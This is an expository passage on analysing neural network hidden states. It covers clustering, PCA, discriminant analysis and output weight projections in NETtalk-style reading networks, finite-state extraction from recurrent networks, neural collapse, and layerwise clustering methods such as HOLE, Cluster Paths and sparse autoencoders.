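The digit network's first layer has 64 hyperplanes in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel, so it can divide the space into as many as 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Even if each of the 60,000 images in the standard training set had its own region, the images would occupy about one region in 300 trillion.

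Most forbidden patterns are therefore forbidden only because no training image produced them. A new image whose pattern never occurred in training belongs to no class under the equations, although the network still assigns it one. Yerrapati and colleagues prove that the set of recorded patterns stops growing once there are enough examples. This must be true whenever the number of possible patterns is finite, and the proof gives no useful limit on how many examples are enough.

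In practice, an analyst can examine only the regions that contain data, so the results depend on the sample, as they do in cluster analysis. Decision regions in the last hidden layer avoid this problem because their number depends on the outputs. If the digit network's answer is the digit with the highest output, its last hidden layer has at most ten decision regions, and ten weighted sums are enough to place any hidden state in one of them.

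## When do clusters misdescribe what a network does?

Output units use weighted sums to separate hidden states, so states that lie close together can still lead to different answers. The NETtalk cluster tree was built from averaged hidden states, so it could not show how often this happens in a trained network. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria examined a later reading network word by word and compared several ways of describing its hidden states.

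### A network that reads "give" correctly

The network was a variant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. It received 13 letters at a time and had to pronounce the middle one. It had two sets of 38 output units, with one unit per phoneme in each set, because a letter such as the "x" in "box" makes two sounds. Bullinaria trained the network on 2,998 one-syllable words. It learned to pronounce all of them, including many irregular ones, and pronounced 98.8% of 166 invented test words correctly. He gave it about ten times as many hidden units as the task required so that it could survive damage and serve as a model of reading disorders after brain injury.

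The training words produce 12,744 hidden states, one for each letter. Bullinaria first averaged the states for each of the 65 main letter-sound pairs and clustered the averages by Euclidean distance. Vowels and consonants formed separate groups, as in NETtalk, and so did silent letters. Oddly, the "k" pronounced as in "kit" joined the silent letters.

He then clustered 72 states for the letter "i". The tree seemed to divide the long "i" of "five" from the short "i" of "hit". But it grouped "give" with "gibe", "five" and "fife", and "pint" with "hint", "mint" and "tint". It also put a family of long-vowel words, including "find" and "kind", in the short-vowel branch. The network pronounced all these words correctly, but an analyst who saw only the tree would conclude that it had learned that a final "e" lengthens the vowel and had missed the exceptions.

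A tree of 68 states for "a" and "o" had a different fault. It grouped the "a" words well by sound, with each average near the middle of its group, but the averages for "o" were apparently closer to one another than to the words they represented.

A small invented layer reproduces the problem with "give". Its first two units respond to the letters after the "i", and its third responds to the length of the vowel. The output unit for long "i" has weights of 0, 0 and 10 and a threshold of 5.

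| Word | Vowel | Hidden state | Weighted sum minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| gibe | long | (0.9, 0.9, 0.7) | 2 |
| give | short | (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) | −2 |
| tint | short | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | −3 |
| pint | long | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 3 |

The output unit classifies all four words correctly. But in the hidden layer, "give" is 0.41 from "gibe" and 1.00 from "tint", while "pint" is 0.61 from "tint" and 1.14 from "gibe". Every linkage rule therefore pairs the words by spelling. The clusters correctly group similar states, but they don't show how the network pronounces the words.

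### Why distances bunch together

Bullinaria also objected that clustering "doesn't make much sense anyway" because the distances hardly differed. Their mean and standard deviation were 4.0 and 0.6 for the 65 averages, 3.8 and 0.8 for the "i" states, and 4.4 and 0.9 for the "a" and "o" states.

Distances tend to bunch together when a space has many dimensions, and Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives a short derivation. A squared distance is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. Suppose there are m units and the terms are independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then, approximately:

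- the mean distance is √(mμ), which grows with m
- the standard deviation of the distances is σ/(2√μ), which does not
- the second divided by the first is σ/(2μ√m), which shrinks as m grows

This happens because large differences on some units offset small ones on others, much as the average of many dice rolls is always close to 3.5. If activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results are:

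| Hidden units | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 30 | 2.22 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 300 | 7.07 | 0.24 | 3% |

The units of a trained network are not independent, and Bullinaria's distances vary more than independent units would allow. Their relative spread was 15% for the averages and 21% for the "i" states, while 300 independent units with a mean distance of about 4 could produce a spread of at most about 12%. The extra spread is a sign of structure in the hidden states, which is consistent with the sensible upper branches of the first tree.

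Nearly equal distances can still be informative. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, quote the classic worry, from a 1999 paper by Beyer and colleagues, that "virtually every data point is then as good as any other". They treat each observed point as a true position plus random noise in every dimension, and calculate how often the noise changes which of two points is nearer. For example, suppose that points X and Y have the same true position, that Z differs from them by 0.1 on every unit, and that the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their formula gives:

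| Hidden units | Typical distance from X to Y | Typical distance from X to Z | Chance that Y is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 300 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 88% |
| 3,000 | 15.5 | 16.4 | over 99.9% |

As the number of units grows, Z stays about 6% farther away than Y, but the nearer point becomes more likely to be the right one. This is because the true difference between the squared distances grows in proportion to the number of units, while the noise grows only with its square root. If just a few units carried the difference, adding more would add only noise, and the order of the two distances would become close to random.

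Bunched distances therefore make a tree fragile, but they are a poor explanation for the misplaced words. Noise would have scattered the exceptions among the branches, but they ended up with words spelled like them. Bullinaria also found exceptions in the wrong clusters when he trained the network with only 30 hidden units, which should reduce the bunching.

### Plotting the states in two dimensions

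Principal component analysis rotates the axes of activation space. The first new axis, or component, runs in the direction in which the states vary most. Each later component runs in the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The analyst plots the states on the first two or three components and ignores the rest. In the invented layer, the first component combines units 1 and 2 and accounts for 81% of the variance. It separates "gibe" and "give" from "tint" and "pint" but shows almost nothing about the vowel.

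In Bullinaria's network, the first two principal components separated the averages for vowels, consonants and silent letters. Among individual words, "give" and the "-ind" family were again in the wrong groups. The first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot would leave out about three-quarters of the variance. With 30 hidden units, it would still leave out 62%.

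Multidimensional scaling places the points on a plane and adjusts them until the order of the distances between them, from shortest to longest, matches the original order as closely as possible. For the averages, the rank correlation between the distances on the plane and the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. For the sample of individual words, it was 0.90, compared with 0.83. The exceptions tended to move to the edges of their clusters but were still in the wrong clusters. A perfect map would have the same problem, because "give" is also close to "gibe" in the original space. With larger sets of words, the correlations fell, and words that belonged together were often placed far apart.

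Principal component analysis assumes that the directions with the most variance matter most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), using networks with 32 binary inputs. Each network learned to report the value of one input and the parity of four others, both with perfect accuracy on new inputs. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report that the single input explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the parity only about 5%.

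A plot of the first two components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the single input, but did not show the parity. The network's accuracy on parity rose above chance only when the researchers kept at least the top four components of its hidden states. They had similar trouble with t-SNE, a mapping method that concentrates on near neighbours, once the network had enough easy features to output.

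The output layer of this network uses at most two directions in activation space, one for each answer. Lampinen and colleagues point out that none of the other directions affect its behaviour, however much the states vary along them.

Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons why the easy feature explained more variance than parity. The network learns the easy feature first, and training it on parity first narrowed the gap. Parity, like XOR, can also be computed through different intermediate boundaries, which spreads its variance over more directions. They also found that features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Exceptions such as "give" are rare, and their pronunciation depends on several letters at once, so the same effects may have hidden them in Bullinaria's plots.

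### Discriminant analysis and the random-group test

Discriminant analysis, which Wiles and Ollila used to find regions for red and blue objects, starts from labels. It finds the axis along which the labelled groups are farthest apart relative to the total spread of the points. For two groups, this separation is the variance between them divided by the total variance. The ratio reaches 1 when every point within a group has the same position on the axis.

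Bullinaria used the analysis to look for an axis that separates long "i" from short "i". With 160 hidden states, the score was 1.0000, and it was still 1.0000 when he assigned the states to two groups at random. The axis has 300 adjustable weights, one for each hidden unit, and needs to satisfy only 160 conditions, so the analysis can find a perfect axis whatever the labels are.

For all 511 "i" sounds in the training words (239 long and 272 short), the score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. The random score is close to the 0.59 expected by chance, which is the number of hidden units divided by one less than the number of states (300/510). The axis for the real groups scored much higher, but it failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly.

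Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words by combining initial consonants, vowels and endings, in order to locate the axis more precisely. The score was now 0.83, but 2,454 long-vowel items and 3,828 short-vowel items lay in the range where the two groups overlapped. Discriminant analysis favors compact groups, and training does little to produce them. A logistic output is already 0.993 at a net input of 5 and cannot rise above 1, so states well past the boundary can be widely spread with almost no effect on the error.

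He next adjusted the axis in small steps until it classified all 14,766 items correctly, with a score of 0.73. But most of the items near the border on this axis were not the ones for which the network's output was borderline. Bullinaria reported in 1994 that the same procedure could also separate the training states into random groups.

The formula for counting regions, R(n, d), explains why. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can divide n points into two labelled groups in 2 × R(n − 1, d) ways, provided the points have no special alignment. For the four XOR inputs this gives 2 × 7 = 14, the number of functions a single threshold unit can compute on them. For 511 states, a hyperplane can produce more than 99.9% of all possible labellings with 300 hidden units, but practically none with 30.

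Bullinaria's smaller network is consistent with this. With 30 hidden units, the procedure could still separate long from short vowels but could no longer separate random groups. He suggests using random groups to check how far to trust such an axis. The risk was lower for Wiles and Ollila because they had far more scenes than hidden units.

### The sums that the output units compute

An analyst does not have to search for these axes, because the output weights already define them. The output weight projection of a hidden state for output unit j is:

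pⱼ = W₁ⱼh₁ + W₂ⱼh₂ + … + Wₙⱼhₙ − θⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden unit i to output unit j, θⱼ is the output unit's threshold, and pⱼ is its net input. Since the logistic function always rises, ordering the hidden states by pⱼ also orders them by the unit's output. The last column of the table for the invented layer is such a projection, and it puts "give" on the same side as "tint".

Bullinaria plotted the "i" states with the projection for short "i" on one axis and the projection for long "i" on the other. Each word, including the exceptions, had a positive value for its own vowel and a negative value for the other. The words nearest the border between the two groups were mainly exceptions such as "pint", regular words that resemble exceptions, such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations, such as "wind".

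To compare this with discriminant analysis, he used the diagonal of the plot, which runs from long "i" to short "i". The states score only 0.72 along it, less than on any of the axes he had found for the real groups. A higher score therefore did not mean a better description of the network. The angles between the axes show how far the searches had missed:

| Hidden units | Angle from discriminant axis to output weight axis | Angle after adjusting the discriminant axis |
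|---|---|---|
| 300 | 113° | 63° |
| 30 | 24° | 3° |

In the small network, which had few spare units, the adjusted axis almost matched the one the network uses. In the large network, even an axis that classified every item correctly was 63° away from the one the network uses.

The projections always agree with the network's answers because they are those answers before the final step. They are useful only if analysts can learn something more from them, and Bullinaria used them to explain what happens when the network is damaged. He multiplied all the weights and thresholds by a factor below 1. As the factor shrinks, every hidden activation approaches 0.5, so all the hidden states move towards the same point. In his test, the states moved roughly in parallel, and those nearest a border crossed it first.

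These words were mostly uncommon exceptions, which the damaged network then pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that mainly affects irregular words, make the same kind of error. Bullinaria found a similar pattern with four other kinds of damage, but not when he capped the size of the weights. Capping moved the words very unevenly, and the ones nearest a border did not necessarily cross first.

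### What each hidden unit contributes

A projection adds up the effects of all the hidden units. In 1989 Sanger introduced contribution analysis, which keeps them separate. Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* defines a contribution as the product of the hidden unit's activation, its weight to the output unit, and the sign of the target (1 if the output unit should be on, −1 if off). A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. A very active unit contributes little if its output weight is small.

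In the invented layer, units 1 and 2 contribute nothing, although they account for most of the distance between the words. Unit 3 contributes 7 for "gibe" and −3 for "give". The negative value means that unit 3 wrongly pushes the output unit toward turning on for "give", and only the threshold keeps it off.

Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then ran principal component analysis on the values for one output unit or one hidden unit at a time. The analysis of an output unit shows how the contributions to it are divided among the hidden units, and the analysis of a hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

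Contributions can also show how much an answer depends on a single unit. Bullinaria divides each contribution by the total net input, including the threshold. If the ratio is above 1, removing that contribution reverses the answer. For "gibe" the ratio is 3.5, so removing unit 3's contribution would reverse the answer. In a simple model he studied with Chater, the answer for every input depended on at least one such contribution when the network was as small as possible, but no answer did once the network had more than about 150 hidden units.

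### More layers and other output codes

Output weight projections suited the reading network because it had a single hidden layer and one output unit for each sound. Bullinaria warns that these projections will be much less simple for networks with more complicated outputs. The original NETtalk coded each sound as a pattern across many output units, so no single projection corresponds to long "i". The boundary between two sounds is also usually curved in activation space, because the logistic function is applied to each output before the outputs are compared with each sound's code.

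In a network with several hidden layers, the output weights apply only to the last hidden layer. States in earlier layers affect the output through further nonlinear units, so the output generally can't be computed as a fixed weighted sum of those states.

Connections that skip a layer cause another problem. In a network that has them, such as the 1986 XOR network with one hidden unit, the hidden activations alone do not determine the answer. Shultz and Elman studied networks that add hidden units one at a time during training, each in a new layer, and connect every input and hidden unit directly to the output. They computed contributions for all the connections to the output. One task was a continuous version of XOR, with 100 points in four quadrants and the same answer for diagonally opposite quadrants. Principal component analysis of the contributions produced four clusters of 25 points,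 one for each quadrant.

The result depends on how the analyst prepares the contributions. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, compared three versions on this task:

| Multiplied by sign of target? | Rescaled to equal variance? | What the components showed |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the four quadrants, but no clear role for any one component |
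| no | yes | the two inputs first, then the XOR answer |
| no | no | the XOR answer first (44.3% of the variance), then the two inputs (26.1% and 25.6%) |

They recommend the last version, which neither rescales the contributions nor uses the target. Rescaling removes the differences in weight that contributions should capture, and a network does not have the target when it computes its answer. On the harder task of telling apart two interlocking spirals, only this version showed a separation, but the two components that best separated the spirals still put 22 of the 194 points on the wrong side. The network itself classified all 194 correctly.

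Shultz and colleagues could see which version was clearest because they already knew the structure of each problem. An analyst who does not know what a network has learned cannot choose this way. The contributions that Shultz and colleagues computed include only direct connections to the output, so they miss any effect one hidden unit has through another.

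## What does clustering find in recurrent and deep networks?

Bullinaria's reading network had one hidden layer, and each hidden state depended only on the 13 letters in its input. A recurrent network receives its previous hidden state along with each new input, so its states also depend on earlier inputs. A deep network produces a hidden state at each layer for every input. Researchers have clustered the hidden states of both kinds of network.

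### Predicting the next word

In a simple recurrent network, the hidden state at step t is:

hₜ = g(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is a copy of the previous hidden state, W and U are tables of weights, b is the list of biases and g is the activation function.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a text of about 27,500 words. The text consisted of 10,000 sentences of two or three words, with no breaks between them. Each of the 29 different words had its own input unit, so the input code made all pairs of words equally different. The network went through the text six times.

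The next word is rarely certain, so Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed the same sentence opening. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

He then averaged the hidden states for each word and clustered the 29 averages. Verbs and nouns formed the two main branches. The verbs split by whether they needed a direct object, and the nouns split into animate and inanimate. Humans were separate from animals, large animals from small ones, and breakable things from food. These groupings all came from word order, because the program that generated the sentences allowed only certain nouns with each verb.

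Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the text through the network without more training. The average hidden state for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Training had never linked "zog" to any class, so its place must have come from the words before it.

That result also illustrates a weakness of the method that Tony Plate pointed out to Elman. Words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their average hidden states will be similar even in a network that has learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered all the individual states. Each state fell within its own word's branch, and the upper branches stayed the same. Averaging had therefore not created the groups, but training may not have created them either, because an untrained network's states also depend on the current word and the words before it.

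Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's study with a network that matched the word frequencies less closely. When they averaged the hidden states by current word, as Elman had, the tree separated nouns and verbs poorly. Averaging by the next word gave much clearer classes, as did averaging the change in hidden state that each word caused.

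They then clustered the words without the network, using how often each of the other words followed them in the text. The tree closely resembled the one built from the network's states averaged by current word. As with the spelling table for NETtalk's vowels, the network had learned structure that was already in the data.

### A sentence as a path

A cluster tree shows which states are similar but not how one state leads to the next. To study these transitions, Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats" (*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, 1991). The verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", although "Mary" is closer. The network failed when it received the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and the share of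 complex ones rose in stages to 75%.

Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states and followed their position word by word. Different components separated different grammatical properties:

| Principal components | What they separate |
|---|---|
| 2 | singular and plural subjects of the main clause |
| 4 | nouns and verbs |
| 1 and 3 | subjects and objects; verbs that require, allow or exclude an object |
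| 1 and 11 | main clauses and relative clauses at different depths |

The sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" differ in whether the main subject is singular or plural. Along component 2, the hidden-state paths for the two sentences stayed apart throughout the relative clause and came together after the main verb, when the subject's number was no longer needed. The path for a relative clause had the same shape as the path for a main clause but lay in another part of the space. Each further level of embedding shifted the path again, but the pattern broke down after about three levels.

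An analyst who plotted only the first two or three components would have missed component 11, which shows depth most clearly. But searching through 70 components risks mistaking chance for a real pattern, since some components will separate any handful of sentences by chance. Elman reports that the pattern for relative clauses held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that pattern.

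### Extracting a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. To extract one from a recurrent network, an analyst runs many strings through the network, clusters the hidden states and treats each cluster as a machine state. The analyst then records which cluster follows each cluster for each input symbol, and merges machine states that produce the same outputs for every later sequence of inputs.

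The OR/AND network for XOR can serve as an example. If its previous answer replaces one of its two inputs, it computes the parity of a sequence of any length. There are three possible hidden states, each of which forms its own cluster:

| Cluster | Hidden state (OR, AND) | Output | Next cluster if input is 0 | Next cluster if input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | A | B |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | B | C |
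| C | (1, 1) | 0 | A | B |

A and C have the same output and the same successors, so they are a single machine state. Merging them leaves two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", which is the right answer.

But A and C are farther from each other than either is from B. If the analyst had asked for two clusters, B would have joined A or C. If it had joined C, an input of 0 would lead from the combined cluster sometimes to A and sometimes back to itself, so the extracted machine would no longer have a definite next state for that input.

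Much of the early work used the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar from psychological experiments on learning. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found that the clusters of hidden states carried information about the whole path through a grammar, to the extent that it helped prediction. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), they reported that a network could become a perfect recogniser for a finite-state grammar.

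### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted machine may be an illusion. He started from the definition of a machine state used in the merging step, where two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Nearby hidden states may not meet this condition, because in some networks the distance between them grows at every step.

One of his illustrations is the rule "double x and keep only the part after the decimal point", with output A below 1/3, B from 1/3 to 2/3 and C above 2/3. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301 gives:

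| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Second start | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |
| Outputs | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, C | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, A |

The outputs agree until step 8. Smaller clusters would only postpone the disagreement. Kolen showed the same effect by starting a network with three tanh units from a thousand states within 0.01 of one point. By step 17 some gave one output and some the other, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network's states occupy.

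His second argument is that the way an observer divides the space can determine what kind of machine appears. Suppose an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length, such as rrrlll or rrrrlll. Across all possible speeds, the runs can be any length. No finite-state machine can produce exactly this set of strings, because it would have to count without limit, but a context-free grammar can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the dot moves as before, but the strings contain three matching runs and a context-free grammar is no longer enough.

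This argument is weaker when a network has an output unit, because the unit's weights define a boundary that the observer did not choose. The observer still chooses how to cluster the hidden states.

In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), Kolen argued that the clusters researchers had attributed to training can appear without it. If a network moves nearby states closer together at each step, the effect of older inputs shrinks, so the hidden states group by the most recent symbols whatever the network has learned. Kolen gave a network with two hidden units random weights and ran all Reber strings of up to eight symbols through it. The states clustered by the last two input symbols, which are enough to determine the state of the Reber grammar.

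So extraction fails over long sequences if small differences grow. If they shrink, it can succeed but may reveal little about learning.

### How well does extraction work?

Some early researchers responded by changing the network instead of the analysis. Kolen describes a 1993 network by Zeng and colleagues that forces each hidden unit to one of two values, and a 1994 network by Das and Mozer that clusters its own states during training. Both networks make the states discrete by design, so neither is evidence that an ordinary network has discrete states.

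Later methods rely less on distance alone. State merging starts with a separate machine state for every string prefix and combines states that appear equivalent. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses such a method to recover faithful machines from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small finite-state languages. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) extracts machines from a network trained to predict language, using an algorithm that needs no knowledge of the network's weights or layout.

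How well clustering works depends heavily on the type of language the network was trained on. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic* compares the clusters of trained networks with the known states of the machines that generated the training strings. For finite-state languages, the clusters matched these states, especially in well-trained networks. Clustering was much less accurate for context-free languages, and the study concludes that clusters are an unreliable summary of networks that process natural language.

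One reason is that a network can solve such tasks without settling into a finite set of states. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, accepts that regions of activation space can reliably stand for machine states, but it also describes networks that learned to process context-free and even context-sensitive languages through the movement of the hidden state. When a network counts by moving its hidden state a little further with each symbol, any division into clusters sets an artificial limit on the count.

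Researchers now commonly study recurrent networks as Kolen recommended, as dynamical systems, which are described by how their state changes over time. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains that researchers look for fixed points, where the hidden state stops changing, and slow points, where it changes very little.

### Neural collapse in the last layer

In deep classifiers, clusters of hidden states often match the output classes closely in the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It develops when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly. The states of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages move until they are all equally far apart. With K equally common classes, the cosine of the angle between any two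 averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(K − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96°. Each output unit's weights also line up with the average for its class, so assigning a state to the nearest average gives the same answer as the output units.

This happens because the usual error measure keeps falling as the gap between the right output and the others grows. If the weights are bounded, the error is lowest when each class sits at a single point and the points are as far apart as possible.

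That reasoning concerns states that feed directly into the output units. An earlier layer only has to keep the classes separable by the later layers. For example, suppose we add a second hidden layer to the OR/AND network for XOR, with one threshold unit that turns on when OR − AND is greater than 0.5. That unit is 0 for 00 and 11 and 1 for 01 and 10, so each class collapses to a single point in the second layer. In the first layer, 00 and 11 are still the farthest pair, even though they belong to the same class.

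### HOLE: when do the classes come together?

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) looked for class clusters in every layer of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The network sorted photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 96% accuracy. Athreya and Rosen recorded its states for 200 test images, 20 from each class, and measured distance by the angle between states. Their method tracks how groups merge as the distance threshold grows, which they acknowledge is essentially single-linkage clustering.

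They scored the groups in two ways. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. Homogeneity is the share of images that are in the group with the most images of their class. Purity is high when groups do not mix classes, and homogeneity is high when classes are not split between groups.

| Layers | Purity | Homogeneity | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 1.00 | 0.05–0.07 | 194–199 |
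| 7–9 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.13–0.23 | 159–181 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 52 |
| 11 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 33 |

The lowest possible homogeneity is 0.05. If every image is its own group, each of the ten classes contributes one image, which gives 10 out of 200. The early layers score close to this minimum, and the classes come together mainly in the last two layers. Even there, the images formed 33 groups, so the network had not collapsed them to ten points.

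The early layers may still contain information about class despite their low scores. Athreya and Rosen cut the tree at the distance that gives the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Leaving every image in its own cluster scores 0.715, so a cut with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5 would not be chosen. It would score 0.71, even though it would show a good deal of class structure. A few images between two classes can also merge them through chaining. A hyperplane might separate classes in these layers that this method cannot.

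Adding the strongest random noise to the images raised the number of groups in layer 11 from 33 to 128 and lowered the average share of a class in its largest group from 0.87 to 0.37. Purity barely changed, so the classes had split into smaller groups rather than mixed with each other. The network still classified 68% of the images correctly, so its output boundaries did not depend on each class forming one cluster.

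Athreya and Rosen also studied the language model BERT, trained to label words as names of people, organisations, places or other things. The types merged almost at once in layer 4 but formed separate groups by layer 11. This comparison uses diagrams of at most 75 words or parts of words per layer, so it is weaker evidence than the scores for images.

### Cluster Paths: one label per layer

HOLE examines each layer by itself, while Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, follow each input through several layers. They apply k-means to the hidden states in each of these layers and describe the input by the sequence of clusters it falls into. An input in cluster 2 of the first chosen layer, cluster 5 of the next and cluster 1 of the last has the path 2→5→1.

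They first tested whether paths could expose a shortcut. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, after adding a red patch to 90% of the cat pictures and a blue patch to 90% of the dog pictures. The network was right on 96.5% of similar test pictures, but on only 54% when the patch colours were random. Nearly all of 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths:

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
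|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The paths follow patch colour even more closely than they follow the animal, so they reveal the shortcut. The first three layers had two clusters each, which were too few to separate pictures with red patches from those with patches of other colours. The last layer had a third cluster, which kept them apart.

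In a second test, a network sorted photographs of faces by five types of hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a separate classifier to predict the network's answer from the path alone:

| Information in the path | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the last | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the last | 88% |
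| All layers, 15 clusters in the last | about 90% |

They take the rise from 71% to 81% as a sign that the earlier layers provide context about the network's decisions. But the last layer's state already determines the answer, and the network's own decision regions would reproduce that answer every time. The earlier clusters help because replacing the last state with its nearest cluster centre loses information, and they happen to restore some of it.

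Small changes to the images altered the paths more than the answers. With moderate noise, 90% of the cluster assignments stayed the same and accuracy was 93%. With small shifts, rotations and changes of size, the share of unchanged assignments could fall to about 78% while accuracy stayed above 90%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest using changes in the paths as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable. However, some of these changes are irrelevant, because a state can cross a k-means border that the network doesn't use.

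The method can be applied to much larger networks if the analyst keeps the number of clusters small. An analysis of a vision transformer that recognises 1,000 classes used four selected layers, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters. Of the 800,000 possible paths through these clusters, only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. Because the last layer has only 100 clusters for 1,000 classes, many classes must share a cluster.

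Rare paths can also reveal unfamiliar images. In tests on three image collections, the method ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time, while the best competing method for each collection did so between 79% and 96% of the time. The tested version clusters six summary statistics of each layer instead of the full states, so the result doesn't directly support the original paths. One of the seven sets of unfamiliar images also came from the same collection as the images used to tune the number of clusters.

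### Many features in one state

A cluster label gives each state one description, which can be too little when a state encodes several features at once. In Elman's 1991 network, a single state carried the word class, the number of the subject, the type of verb and the depth of the clause. Separating every combination of ten independent yes-or-no features would take 1,024 clusters but only ten hyperplanes, one for each feature.

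With fewer clusters, the grouping depends on the features that move the state farthest. Suppose three features shift a state by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 along separate axes, so the eight possible states are the corners of a box. K-means with two clusters divides the box across its longest side, so the cluster label records only the first feature. The answer may depend on the other two, as it did on vowel length for "give".

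Sparse autoencoders allow several labels at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the hidden states of the first from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at a time. In a common form, it computes:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here h is the hidden state, f is the list of feature strengths, ĥ is the rebuilt state, and E, D, b and c are learned weights and biases. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus a penalty for active features. K-means also approximates each state, but with exactly one fixed centre. A sparse autoencoder can add several directions, each with its own strength, so a state can be both "plural" and "inside a relative clause".

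These features are easier to interpret than single hidden units, but Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that some still mix several concepts and others respond to patterns too specific to describe easily. They use transcoders, a related method in which sparse features imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding its state. This lets them trace which earlier features activated a later one. They also derived descriptions of features from the weights alone in the language models GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, these descriptions were at least as good as those based on activations.

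Golimblevskaia and colleagues also use clustering for features that mix concepts, but they measure similarity differently. They sample 100 inputs that activate a feature and, for each input, list the earlier features and attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) that contributed most. The similarity of two inputs is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either list. If one input has contributors P, Q and R and another has Q, R and S, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

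Two inputs that activate the feature equally strongly can therefore fall into different groups if their lists of contributors differ. These lists come from the transcoder, so the groups depend on how accurately it imitates the original layer.

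## Do networks that learn the same task form the same structure?

A cluster tree or a set of decision regions describes one trained network. Some of the structure it shows may result from that network's random initial weights and be absent from another network trained on the same task. Sejnowski and Rosenberg checked for this by comparing the cluster trees of three NETtalk networks by eye. Later researchers looked for a way to measure the similarity between networks numerically.

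### Comparing distances instead of units

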